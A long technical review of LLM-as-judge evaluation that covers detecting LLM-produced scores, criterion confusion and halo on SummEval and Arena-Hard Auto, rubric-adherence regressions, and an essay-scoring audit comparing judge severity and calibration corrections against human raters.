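Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Your Judge?*, asked whether a program could tell LLM judges' scores from people's. They trained a small language model to classify the scores for a group of four HelpSteer2 answers as human or LLM-produced, without showing it the answers. It reached an F1 score of 98.1%. F1 combines the share of flagged groups that came from an LLM with the share of LLM groups that were flagged. Adding the text of the answers made no difference. On a dataset with only one score per item, the same approach did little better than 50%, so the model detects LLM judges from how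 each answer's five scores are distributed and combined.

In a version of the detector that also used features of the text, the complexity score was the strongest predictor. This is surprising given Qwen3-Max's alpha of 0.76 on complexity, but a judge can agree closely with people's complexity ratings and still have a small, consistent bias, such as avoiding the lowest score, that a classifier will detect. Sun and colleagues also tested one large judge on 50 balanced answers, whereas Li and colleagues used many judges, including weaker ones.

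When the scores came from a mix of several LLMs, the detector's F1 on HelpSteer2 dropped from 99.8% to as low as 66.9%. Each model evidently departs from human scoring in its own way, so a correction fitted to one judge's scores may not work for another's.

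## SummEval and Arena-Hard Auto: do judges keep the criteria apart?

A rubric with several criteria works as intended only if the judge scores each one separately. If a factual error also lowers the scores for grammar and coherence, the overall score counts that error three times, whatever weights the rubric assigns. This fault is hard to detect in HelpSteer2 because people's own scores for correctness and helpfulness correlate at 0.943. SummEval, a dataset of news summaries, is a better test because its expert raters did distinguish the attributes. Arena-Hard Auto, a chatbot benchmark, has no human ratings for its criteria, so it is much harder to show that a judge is confusing them.

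### SummEval's experts and crowd workers

SummEval contains 1,600 summaries produced by 16 systems from 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles. Three summarization experts and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four attributes.

| Attribute | What the rater scores |
|---|---|
| Coherence | Whether the sentences connect logically and are easy to follow |
| Consistency | Whether anything contradicts the article |
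| Fluency | Whether each sentence is well formed |
| Relevance | Whether the summary keeps the important content |

Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* that the crowd workers rated the four attributes almost interchangeably. A judge that also fails to separate the attributes could therefore look accurate when compared with these workers. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports a Krippendorff's alpha among the experts of 0.80 for consistency, 0.59 for fluency and 0.40 for relevance. Agreement between experts and crowd workers never exceeded 0.25. The studies below compare judges with the experts.

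### Mixed-up scores from GPT-3.5

In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score the summaries on each attribute. The model wrote a short analysis before each score, and the researchers averaged 20 scores per summary. The averages correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.41 for fluency, 0.50 for relevance, 0.57 for consistency and 0.58 for coherence.

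GPT-3.5's score for one attribute sometimes correlated better with the experts' ratings of a different attribute. Its four scores also correlated with each other much more than the experts' did, and its written analyses included comments on attributes the prompt hadn't asked about. GPT-4 agreed better with the experts (0.57 to 0.75), but its scores for different attributes seemed even less distinct from each other.

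Noise in the human ratings could produce part of this pattern, because it lowers the correlations between attributes. If we treat alpha as the reliability of one expert, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of three experts a reliability of 0.67 on relevance and 0.81 on fluency. Even if relevance and fluency were the same quality, the experts' average ratings of them would then correlate at only about √(0.67 × 0.81) ≈ 0.73, provided their errors were unrelated. A judge's scores for the two attributes could correlate at nearly 1, because averaging 20 scores removes most of its random variation.

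Sometimes the difference is too large for noise in the human ratings to explain. *DETECT* (2025) used language models to score simplified German texts. The models' scores for simplicity and meaning preservation correlated above 0.8, whereas people's correlated at 0.25. Noise alone would account for that only if the human ratings had a reliability of about 0.31 or less. The models' scores correlated with people's at 0.77 for meaning preservation but only 0.28 for simplicity. If we used a model's meaning score as its simplicity score, we would expect a correlation with human simplicity ratings of roughly 0.77 × 0.25 ≈ 0.19, which isn't far from the observed 0.28.

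### Damaging one attribute at a time

To get around the limits of correlations, Hu and colleagues edited texts so that each edit would damage one attribute. They applied 18 edits to each of 1,000 good texts: news summaries, dialogue summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables.

| Attribute to damage | Edits |
|---|---|
| Fluency | Repetition, passive voice, inverted word order |
| Grammaticality | Wrong verb forms, swapped words, misspellings |
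| Coherence | Wrong connectives, reordered sentences |
| Simplicity | Uncommon phrases, complex sentences |
| Informativeness | Shortened text, vaguer terms, a deleted sentence |
| Non-hallucination | Invented details, an invented continuation |
| Non-contradiction | A different entity, a conflicting fact, a negation |

One of the originals summarizes a chat in which Josh wants a tablet and Brian tells him other brands are better than Apple. The misspelled version begins "Josh wantts to buy a tablet." The version with a conflicting fact says, in good English, that Brian considers Apple the best brand. Simple rules produced four of the edits, and GPT-4 produced the other fourteen from ten handwritten examples of each.

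The judges scored all versions from 1 to 5 on the seven attributes in the table and on four broader ones: readability, faithfulness, adequacy and overall quality. A misspelling should lower grammaticality and the broader attributes that include it, such as fluency and readability. The scores for everything else should stay put. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) calls a failure of this second kind "distracted evaluation" and defines it as

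R(y | x, p) ≠ R(y_f | x, p)

Here R is the judge's score on criterion p for answer y to prompt x, and y_f is the same answer with an added feature f that is irrelevant to p.

Forty raters checked which attributes each edit damaged by comparing the original and edited versions side by side. For a given attribute, they chose the better version, marked the two as equal, or said they were uncertain. When given detailed definitions, their most common answer matched the researchers' plan for 187 of the 198 combinations of edit and attribute. They disagreed with the plan on some points, for example by not treating repetition as a fluency fault and by counting contradictions as hallucinations too. Hu and colleagues ran the two tests only on combinations where the raters agreed with the plan. The check covered only four of the 1,000 originals, so it supports the design of the edits more than it supports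 every edited text.

The table gives the average fall in GPT-3.5's scores after five of the edits.

| Edit | Grammaticality | Coherence | Simplicity | Informativeness | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.30 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| Conflicting fact | 2.78 | 2.91 | 2.54 | 2.52 | 3.68 |
| Uncommon phrases | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reordered sentences | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
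| Deleted sentence | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

A conflicting fact lowered a text's grammaticality score by 2.78 points, where the largest possible drop is 4, even though its grammar was fine. The drop in informativeness is easier to defend, since a text with a false fact also lacks the true one. But the scores GPT-3.5 gave barely changed when a sentence was missing or the sentences were out of order, even on the attributes these edits were meant to damage.

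This would distort a weighted rubric badly. With equal weights on grammaticality, coherence, simplicity and non-contradiction, the conflicting fact should lower the overall score by 3.68/4 = 0.92 points. GPT-3.5's scores would lower it by 2.98, about three times as much.

Hu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a fifth of the data, and it detected more of the damage than GPT-3.5 did. Deleting a sentence lowered GPT-4's score for overall quality by 0.77 points and GPT-3.5's by 0.10. But GPT-4 was worse at keeping its scores for unrelated attributes unchanged, especially after grammatical errors and contradictions. Prometheus, a 13-billion-parameter model trained for grading, did worst on both tests and hardly distinguished the attributes.

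More detailed definitions made GPT-3.5's scores for different attributes somewhat less alike, but hardly changed its reactions to the edits. People relied on the definitions much more, and their agreement with the plan fell from 94% to 77% when they had only the attribute's name. The models penalized grammatical errors and contradictions even when the prompt contained no criterion, which suggests that they have a default way of grading that the rubric only partly overrides. Telling the model to consider only the stated criterion led to small, inconsistent gains.

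### What an edit can show

Scores for different attributes can correlate because good texts tend to do well on several of them, or because of halo, where one attribute affects the score for another. The correlation doesn't show which explanation is right or, if there is halo, which attribute affected which score. Editing one attribute and scoring the text before and after settles both questions. If an edit makes a text less accurate but leaves its grammar unchanged, a consistent fall in the grammar score is an error, however strongly grammar and accuracy correlate in ordinary texts.

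The size of the effect depends on the edit, though. Most of Hu and colleagues' originals scored close to 5, and some of the edits were blatant. A small factual slip in an ordinary summary might lower its grammar score much less.

A judge must also lower the score for the damaged attribute, not just leave the others unchanged, because a judge that gives every text the same score never penalizes the wrong attribute. *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) found nearly this behavior when it damaged the contribution, soundness or presentation of research papers and asked language models to review them. On average, none of the three attribute scores, including the one for the damaged attribute, moved by more than 0.03 points on a scale from 1 to 4. To test for both requirements, *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) combines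 edits that should change a verdict with edits that shouldn't. It also found that scorers blind to the quality in question could reproduce 55–67% of the labels in five public datasets, so some agreement with human labels is possible without measuring that quality.

Another approach keeps the text and changes the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 medical conversations from the benchmark HealthBench and had a small language model reverse the meaning of each criterion. The judge's verdict should then reverse too, but it did so for only 16.8% of the answers from one chatbot and 32.2% of those from another. Imperfect reversals may explain part of the shortfall. For example, an answer that doesn't mention doctors meets neither "recommends seeing a doctor" nor "advises against seeing a doctor." However, the researchers checked the reversed criteria by hand, and such cases would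 have to be very common to explain rates this low.

### Newer judges on SummEval

Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, look for signs that judges confuse attributes in unedited texts. Their measure, CorrGap, relies on summaries whose human scores differ between attributes. To test consistency, for example, they compare each summary's percentile on consistency with its average percentile on the other three attributes. Among summaries with the same consistency score, the half with the larger differences goes into one group and the rest into another. CorrGap is the difference between the two groups in how well the judge's scores correlate with human scores. If a judge lets fluency or relevance affect its consistency score, the correlation should be lower in the group with the larger differences.

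Li and Chaturvedi compared ordinary judges with FActScore, a method that splits a summary into small claims and computes the share that the article supports, so style has little opportunity to affect the score. With three underlying models, FActScore's CorrGap on consistency was 0.05 to 0.06, which was not statistically significant. The same models used as ordinary judges had significant gaps of 0.12 to 0.22. Most of the other tests, across four datasets, also found significant gaps. The judges' explanations show how this can happen. When asked about a summary's relevance, Llama 3.3 criticized it for being disjointed, which is a matter of coherence.

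Errors in the human ratings could inflate CorrGap. A summary's consistency rating may be far from its other ratings because the raters got it wrong, so the group with large differences probably contains more bad ratings. Even a judge that kept the attributes apart would then do worse in that group. FActScore was compared with the same human ratings, and its result suggests that such errors account for only a small part of the ordinary judges' gaps on consistency. There is no equivalent comparison for relevance, and the experts agreed on it much less.

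Haldar and colleagues recorded the internal activations of two recent judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, just before each gave a score. They broke the activations down into features, of which at most a few hundred were ever active, and looked for those that were active more often on summaries the experts had rated high, or on those they had rated low. Each attribute had its own set of 42 to 87 such features.

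So the activations contain information that could separate the attributes, but the judges' reported scores don't always reflect it well. A simple model fitted to the features and the experts' ratings raised alpha for coherence from 0.50 to 0.68 with Gemma 3 and from 0.59 to 0.68 with Qwen 3.5. On consistency it helped Qwen 3.5 but not Gemma 3, whose reported scores were already better. The experts' ratings also guided the choice of features, so the separate sets partly reflect the experts' own distinctions. Since summaries of the same article could appear in both the training and test data, the fitted models may have learned something about the articles or the summarization systems instead of quality.

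On fluency, the judges' alpha was −0.42 for Gemma 3 and −0.11 for Qwen 3.5, worse than chance, although the fitted models reached 0.56 and 0.60. A severe judge can have a negative alpha even if it ranks the summaries correctly. If experts give nearly every summary a 5 and the judge gives nearly every one a 3, the disagreement within each pair is greater than the disagreement expected from the pooled scores. Haldar and colleagues' rubric asked for text without formatting problems, and all the summaries in SummEval are in lowercase, so a judge that followed the rubric might have marked every summary down. In *SLMJury* (2026), eight small judges had positive rank correlations with people on fluency, from 0.24 to 0.42, but kappas as low as 0.03. This also fits judges that have a modest ability to rank summaries but score them at the wrong level.

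### Arena-Hard Auto: do the criteria explain the verdict?

Arena-Hard Auto consists of 500 difficult user questions. A judge compares each model's answer with an answer from a fixed baseline model. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025), Feuer, Tseng and colleagues gave the judge a rubric with five criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. In a single reply, the judge stated which answer was better on each criterion and by how much, then gave an overall verdict. The researchers converted all six results to a 1-to-5 scale.

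They then asked how well the judge's criterion scores predict its own verdict. For judgment i, with criterion scores f and overall verdict o, the regression is

oᵢ = β₀ + β₁fᵢ₁ + … + β₅fᵢ₅ + εᵢ

The β terms are the weights that fit best, and ε is what they leave unexplained. A second version adds squares and products of the criterion scores. Feuer and colleagues define *schematic adherence* as the higher R² of the two, where

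R² = 1 − Σ(oᵢ − ôᵢ)² / Σ(oᵢ − ō)²

ô is the predicted verdict and ō is the average one. An R² of 1 means that the criterion scores fully determine the verdict.

| Judge | Variance in the verdict left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

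Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges don't follow their rubrics. But the prompt told the judge to decide how to weight the criteria for each question. A judge that did so might base its verdict on correctness for a calculation and on style for a poem, and no single set of weights would fit both. Suppose these are the only two criteria, their scores are unrelated and equally spread, and each determines the verdict on half of the questions. The best linear fit weights them equally and explains only 50% of the variance in the verdicts, even though the judge followed its own criterion scores every time.

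Some of the unexplained variance also arises because the researchers recorded a tie wherever they couldn't extract a score from the judge's reply. In one set-up, this happened for about 13% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's criterion scores and 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's. These failures are far too few to account for 90% unexplained variance on their own.

High schematic adherence doesn't prove that a judge is good either. A judge that forms a general impression and gives the same score for every criterion and for the verdict has an R² of 1. We can use schematic adherence to detect verdicts that have little to do with the criterion scores, but not to distinguish careful weighing from a complete halo effect.

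### Do correlations above 0.93 show confusion?

Feuer and colleagues also report that most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93, averaged over the four judges. They take this as evidence that the judges can't distinguish between the criteria. In measurement theory, the requirement that measures of different things give different results is called discriminant validity.

The study has no human ratings of the five criteria, which weakens its evidence. People's scores on these criteria might also correlate strongly for the same answers, as they do for correctness and helpfulness in HelpSteer2. The models in Arena-Hard Auto's comparison ranged from OPT-125m, a tiny model from 2022, to versions of GPT-4. OPT-125m's answers are probably incorrect, incomplete and badly written all at once.

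The rubric's wording adds to the overlap. Its definition of correctness includes following instructions about style and formatting. The prompt also includes a note, under both correctness and conciseness, that short answers typically score higher. A judge that followed this note would give the two criteria similar scores even if it did not confuse them.

It also matters whether the correlations compare single answers or averages for each model, which Feuer and colleagues don't specify. Averaging can greatly strengthen a correlation. Suppose a quarter of the variance in both correctness and style comes from the model that wrote the answer, and that better models are better at both by the same amount. The remaining three quarters varies from answer to answer and is unrelated between the two criteria. The correlation across single answers is then 0.25. Averaging over 500 questions divides the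 unrelated variance by 500, so the correlation across models becomes

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75/500) ≈ 0.99

A judge could thus keep correctness and style well apart on every answer and still produce almost identical rankings of the models.

If the correlations describe single answers, question-by-question weighting would explain little of DeepSeek-R1-32B's 90% unexplained variance, and its verdicts really would depend little on its criterion scores. In the earlier example with two criteria, raising their correlation from 0 to 0.93 would raise the R² from 0.50 to about 0.97, because changing the weights hardly matters when the scores are nearly the same. If the correlations describe averages, flexible weighting could still explain some of the unexplained variance, but the evidence that judges confuse the criteria is weak. Publishing each judge's correlations across single answers would show which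 case applies.

Averaging also helps explain the study's results with Elo-style ratings, which Arena-Hard Auto computes from verdicts to give each model one number based on its wins and losses. When these ratings replaced single judgments, the linear fit explained 99.8% of the variance and the version with squares and products explained 100%. Feuer and colleagues reasonably argue that the ratings hide the judges' inconsistency. But the 100% is uninformative, because a version with 21 coefficients would fit the ratings of about a dozen models perfectly whatever they were.

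### One request per criterion, or one for the whole rubric?

If judges let their score on one criterion affect the others because they score everything in one reply, separate requests should help. Feuer and colleagues tested this for correctness, conciseness and style. The scores changed dramatically, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same, and they conclude that scoring everything at once did not cause the problems they had found. The stable ranking is weak evidence for that, because the models differ so much in quality that they would probably keep their order even if separate requests removed much of the halo effect.

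*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses "rubric interference" to mean that a judge's verdict on one criterion changes with the other criteria in the same request, even though the answer being judged stays the same. In Sunkavalli's essay test, using a separate request for each criterion halved the halo effect. Neither finding shows whether the scores come closer to human ratings.

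Rao and Callison-Burch tested this in September 2026 with three inexpensive current judges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each judge gave about 5,000 verdicts on nine sets of human-rated texts, first with one request per criterion and eight days later with the whole rubric in one request. The texts included chatbot answers, dialogues, chemistry answers and essays by English learners. Both runs used the same wording for the criteria.

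Accuracy, the share of verdicts that matched the human label, hardly depended on the method. Of the 27 comparisons, one for each judge on each set, only four showed a significant difference. Judging the whole rubric at once raised accuracy on the learner essays by 5.9 points for Luna and 6.1 for Gemini. It lowered accuracy by 5.3 points for Luna on answers to everyday questions and by 4.5 for Gemini on HelpSteer2. Only the two essay gains remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

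The gains on the essays probably came more from less severe scoring than from keeping the criteria apart. Both judges scored the essays too low, but by less when they saw the whole rubric. Luna's average gap shrank from −1.28 to −1.05 levels. Its accuracy rose on syntax, vocabulary and phraseology but fell on cohesion, from 44.6% to 32.6%. This could happen if its scores moved closer together across traits, but accuracy alone can't confirm that.

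The two methods were similarly accurate, but they differed on 24% of Luna's verdicts, 12% of Gemini's and 23% of DeepSeek's. Some of that is ordinary variation between identical requests, which Rao and Callison-Burch measured by repeating a tenth of the whole-rubric requests. On those texts, the two methods agreed with each other less often than identical requests did, by 9.5 points for Luna, 3.5 for Gemini and 10.3 for DeepSeek. A model could have changed during the eight-day gap. If none did, the choice of method altered verdicts without making them reliably better or worse.

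Separate requests cost 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek, and these results give no reason to expect that they improve agreement with people. Researchers should score the calibration set and the texts to be graded with the same method, since a correction fitted to one method's scores may not suit the other's.

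## Essay scoring: severity, halo and correction with human-scored essays

How well a correction works depends on what is wrong with the judge's scores. Adding a constant corrects severity, but not halo or disagreements over single essays. Human raters show the same faults, and *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003) draws on three-quarters of a century of research on them. In August 2026, Sunkavalli applied the same methods to LLM judges and then tested several corrections.

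The audit covers 2,377 student essays. Of these, 977 are Portuguese practice essays for the ENEM, the exam that most Brazilian universities use for admission. The other 1,400 are English essays from ASAP, a 2012 essay-scoring competition. An ENEM essay is scored from 0 to 1,000, with 0 to 200 points, in steps of 40, for each of five competencies: formal written Portuguese, keeping to the topic and genre, choosing and organizing arguments, linking them, and proposing a solution to the problem.

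Twelve judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored each Portuguese essay three times, and eleven of them did the same for the English essays. Sunkavalli, an independent researcher working alone, pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and analysis rules before collecting any scores. The corrections and some of the checks came later, so they are exploratory.

### The many-facet Rasch model

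The many-facet Rasch model splits a score into the quality of the essay, the severity of whoever scored it and the difficulty of the criterion. The audit uses this version:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability that a judge gives an essay level k on one competency, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the level below. θ is the essay's quality, α the judge's severity and δ the competency's difficulty. ρ allows for a shift between the three rounds of scoring, and τₖ is how hard it is to get from level k − 1 to level k. The unit is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds.

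The human scores have a severity of 0 by definition. If the right-hand side equals 1 for the human scores, an essay has a 73% chance of a 160 rather than a 120. That chance rises to 80% with the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B (severity −0.38), and falls to 21% with the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (severity 2.34).

The fitted model gives an expected score for each combination of essay, judge and competency. A residual is the observed score minus the expected one. If the model expects 130 and the judge gives 160, the residual is +30. Analysts usually divide the residual by the spread the model predicts for that score. The expected score accounts for the essay's quality and the judge's severity, so residuals contain whatever these two don't explain.

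Exam boards use the model because each essay usually goes to only a few raters, and some students get harsher raters than others. In the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009), Thomas Eckes applies it to 18 trained raters of a foreign-language writing test. Two raters' scores had a correlation of 0.66, yet one rater gave 16 of 21 essays a higher score than the other did, and none a lower score. In Sunkavalli's audit every judge scored every Portuguese essay, so simple averages also measure severity, and they rank the judges in the same order as the model does.

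### A 219-point spread in severity

On the Portuguese essays, the judges' average gap from the human score ranged from −189 to +30 points, but their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. The table shows seven of the twelve judges. Its last column is derived from the identity that the mean squared gap equals the square of the average gap plus the variance of the gaps.

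| Judge | Average gap (judge minus people) | Correlation | RMSE | RMSE without the average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 | 181 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 165 | 163 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 165 | 160 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 170 | 161 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 | 158 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 216 | 157 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 | 153 |

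Adding a constant to a judge's scores doesn't change their correlation with human ratings, so someone choosing a judge by correlation would pick Claude Opus 4.6, even though it scores essays 147 points too low on average. Weighted kappa is little help, because a low value can mean the judge is too harsh, too lenient or inconsistent.

Raw RMSE can also be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the worst RMSE of all twelve judges, but the best once its average gap from the human scores is removed.

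Sunkavalli also tested whether removing severity would change the judges' ranking by weighted kappa. A few judges with adjacent ranks swapped places, but chance could explain each swap, and the test could only have detected large changes.

On the English essays, all eleven judges scored lower than people on all four sets. The spread between the most and least severe judge was 15% to 33% of the score range, while the averages of the two trained raters differed by 1% or less. Two raters are a small sample, though. Eckes's 18 raters were also extensively trained, and their severities still covered about a third of the range of the students' proficiency. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), human raters varied more in average severity than the models did, but the models varied more in how they ranked the writers. So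 judges don't always differ in severity more than people do.

### How good are the Portuguese human scores?

The official ENEM has at least two people grade each essay and brings in another if their scores differ too much. The audit's scores lack this safeguard because they come from Essay-BR, a corpus that Marinho, Anchiêta and Moura (2021) collected from two websites where students submit practice essays. Each essay has one set of scores, with no record of who gave them, and the researchers had to convert the sites' scales to the official one.

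Silveira, Barbosa and Mauá (2024), in *A New Benchmark for Automatic Essay Scoring in Portuguese*, had two experienced graders re-score 386 essays from one of these sites. The RMSE was 128 points between the two graders, but 264 between one grader and the website's scores and 238 between the other grader and the website's scores. Most of the audit's judges were closer to the website's scores than these graders were, even before any correction, though on different essays. A large gap between a judge's scores and the website's is therefore weak evidence that the judge is wrong.

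The other site supplied more than four-fifths of the original Essay-BR corpus, and its scores are skewed towards the top of the scale compared with the official exam. Silveira and colleagues suggest that the site either inflates scores or receives few weak essays. If it inflates scores, some of the judges' apparent severity is due to the site's leniency. The twelve judges average 88 points below the human scores, but it is unknown how much of that gap is due to their own severity. The 219-point spread between judges is unaffected because it doesn't depend on the human scores.

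### Severity that changes with quality

Adding a constant to a judge's scores can only correct them if the judge is equally severe on all essays. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points higher than people did, and the strongest fifth 216 points lower.

Much of this could be an artifact of regression to the mean. The top fifth includes essays whose one human score was high partly by luck, and any second opinion on those essays will tend to be lower. The English essays allow a fairer test because each has two human scores. Sunkavalli sorted them by one rater's score and measured the judges' gap from the other rater, whose errors are unrelated to the sorting. On two of the four sets, all eleven judges were still relatively generous to weak essays and harsh on strong ones. The pattern was absent on another set and reversed on a set of long narratives.

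Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, found that newer judges used a similarly narrow range of scores. They had 18 open-weight models score 1,000 American school essays from 1 to 6. Of the models' scores, 97% were a 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human scores. Kimi K2.6 scored only 0.01 points too low on average, but it used a narrow range like the rest. The models' average errors ranged from 0.49 points too low to 0.28 too high, so it is wrong to call LLMs in general harsh or lenient graders.

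They also tried four proprietary models on 50 of the essays. The best, Claude Fable 5.1, reached a weighted kappa of 0.75, about the same as the agreement between two human raters, but with so few essays the 95% interval is wide, from 0.59 to 0.85.

### Halo, and a result that reversed

If a general impression raises all five scores for one essay and lowers them for another, the residuals will rise and fall together. Sunkavalli therefore measured halo as the average correlation between residuals for different competencies.

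The planned analysis compared the judges' halo on the Portuguese competencies with that of trained raters on ASAP sets 7 and 8, the English sets with separate trait scores. The judges averaged 0.26 and the raters 0.15. The difference just exceeded the margin of 0.10 fixed in advance, which suggested that judges' halo is at or above the human range.

But the judges and the human raters had scored different essays, in different languages, on different traits. When Sunkavalli had the judges score the English traits too, and fitted a single model to the human and judge scores together for each set, the result was the opposite of the earlier one.

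| Comparison | Judges | Trained raters |
|---|---|---|
| Planned: Portuguese essays against English ones | 0.15 to 0.49 | 0.00 to 0.07 (set 7), 0.26 (set 8) |
| Same essays and traits, ASAP set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36, median 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Same essays and traits, ASAP set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58, median 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo on either set than the rater with the higher halo figure. Sunkavalli prefers this estimate and finds no credible evidence that judges exceed trained raters, but still regards the question as open. The check followed a reviewer's objection to the planned comparison, and Sunkavalli admits that the opposite result might not have prompted such scrutiny. Haldar and colleagues likewise found that two judges distinguished the four SummEval criteria about as sharply as the experts did.

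The raters' halo figures rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59 between the two analyses, although their ratings were the same. This is probably because the model estimates an essay's quality from the scores it receives. When it has only the two raters' scores, much of their general impression goes into the quality estimate, leaving little in the residuals. After the eleven judges' scores are added, the estimate mostly reflects those scores. A rater whose general impression of an essay is better than the judges' scores suggest then has positive residuals on every trait, which counts as halo even if the rater is right.

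So the later comparison may be unfair to the raters. A halo of 0.3 in one study also can't be compared with a halo of 0.3 in another, because the figure depends on the traits, the texts and the other raters in the model.

A comparison that keeps the judges, essays and competencies the same avoids most of this trouble. Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper judges score 125 Portuguese essays again, with a separate call for each competency. Median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six judges.

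### Three corrections

To test corrections, Sunkavalli repeatedly drew up to 100 human-scored essays as a calibration set, fitted each correction to them and measured the error on 400 other essays. With x as the judge's score, the three corrections are:

- **Mean offset:** x + (average human score − average judge score). Every essay moves by the same amount.
- **Linear map:** a + b·x. This can also stretch or shrink the scale.
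- **Equipercentile map:** G⁻¹(F(x)). F(x) is the share of judge scores at or below x, and G is the same function for human scores. A judge score that beats 70% of the judge's scores becomes the human score that beats 70% of the human scores.

| Correction, fitted to 100 essays | Average RMSE on other essays |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Mean offset | 160 |
| Linear map | 154 |
| Equipercentile map | 178 |

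The gap between the offset and the linear map is too small to be sure of. The equipercentile map did poorly, which is more surprising because it is the most flexible of the three. Sunkavalli attributes the poor result to overfitting, a real risk because, as Albano (2016) notes in *equate Package Vignette*, the map needs an estimate for every distinct score. Cambridge Assessment's *The biggest equating study in the world ever* found that an equipercentile method was among the best for matching exam papers only when samples were 500 or larger.

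But overfitting can't be the main reason here. Let s be the standard deviation of the human scores, about 180 points, and r the judge's correlation with them, about 0.515 on average. The straight line with the smallest squared error shrinks the judge's scores until their spread is r·s, and it leaves an RMSE of

s·√(1 − r²) = 180 × 0.857 ≈ 154

A map that gives the judge's scores the full human spread leaves

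s·√(2(1 − r)) = 180 × 0.985 ≈ 177

An equipercentile map stretches the judge's scores to match the human spread, which also enlarges the judge's errors, so it would end up near 177 even with unlimited essays. The same calculations suggest that the audit's linear map was an ordinary regression line. Sunkavalli calls it "linear equating," but the method Albano defines by that name matches the spread of the judge's scores to that of the human scores and should have given about 177.

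The better map depends on the purpose. Regression has the smallest error, but it pulls every score towards the average, so very few essays would get 900 points. An equipercentile map gives about as many high and low scores as people do, but it gets more individual essays badly wrong. Rangel and Davalos saw this trade-off when they used 100 human-scored essays to reset the boundaries between their best judge's score levels. The judge then gave a 5 or 6 to 53% of the essays that people had scored 5 or 6, up from 9%, but the share of all essays with scores off by two points or more also rose, from 7% to 20%.

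None of these maps can settle a disagreement about a particular essay. Suppose a judge gives two essays 500 points each and people give them 400 and 700. Any formula that uses only the judge's score gives both essays the same corrected score, so at least one is still off by 150 points or more.

Repeating the call doesn't help much either. Differences between repeated calls made up only 8% of the variance in the Portuguese totals, while 14% came from judges disagreeing about particular essays. Even with three calls averaged, the best judge was closer than a second trained rater to a human score on only one of the four English sets.

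Reducing this kind of disagreement takes extra information. When Rangel and Davalos averaged three judges and added essay length, weighted kappa reached 0.76 with 100 human-scored essays, slightly above the 0.745 for two human raters. However, length alone reached 0.69, higher than any of the 18 open-weight judges without correction. The human scores in this dataset depend heavily on length, so part of the gain comes from reproducing that dependence. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length to score essays when the result has consequences for the student.

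### Pass or fail

Sunkavalli also set a pass mark of 600 points and looked at Nova Lite, the most severe of the cheaper judges. A false fail is an essay that passes on the human score but fails on the judge's, and a false pass is the reverse. Percentages are of all essays.

| Correction | False fails | False passes | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 1% | 57% |
| Mean offset | 10% | 16% | 26% |
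| Linear map | 10% | 16% | 26% |
| Equipercentile map | 14% | 14% | 28% |

The offset removes most of the false fails, but a quarter of the essays are still on the wrong side of the pass mark, and the judge now passes 6% more essays than people do. The equipercentile map matches the human pass rate but makes slightly more mistakes overall. Sunkavalli concludes that no judge in the audit should make pass/fail decisions unassisted. Since the single human scores are so noisy, a good human grader would probably misclassify many of these essays too.

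The English essays give a firmer comparison. With one trained rater's score as the standard and a pass mark of 4 out of 6, the other trained rater had a false-fail rate of 4%. The uncorrected judges' rates ranged from 11% to 86%, with a median of 66%.

### How many human-scored essays does an offset need?

If the gap between judge and human scores has a standard deviation of s_gap across essays, an offset estimated from n essays has a standard error of s_gap/√n, and applying it to new essays gives an expected RMSE of s_gap·√(1 + 1/n). In the Portuguese data, s_gap is about 160 points.

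| Human-scored essays | 95% margin on the offset | Expected RMSE | RMSE in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about ±100 | 168 | 167 |
| 30 | ±57 | 163 | 162 |
| 100 | ±31 | 161 | 160 |

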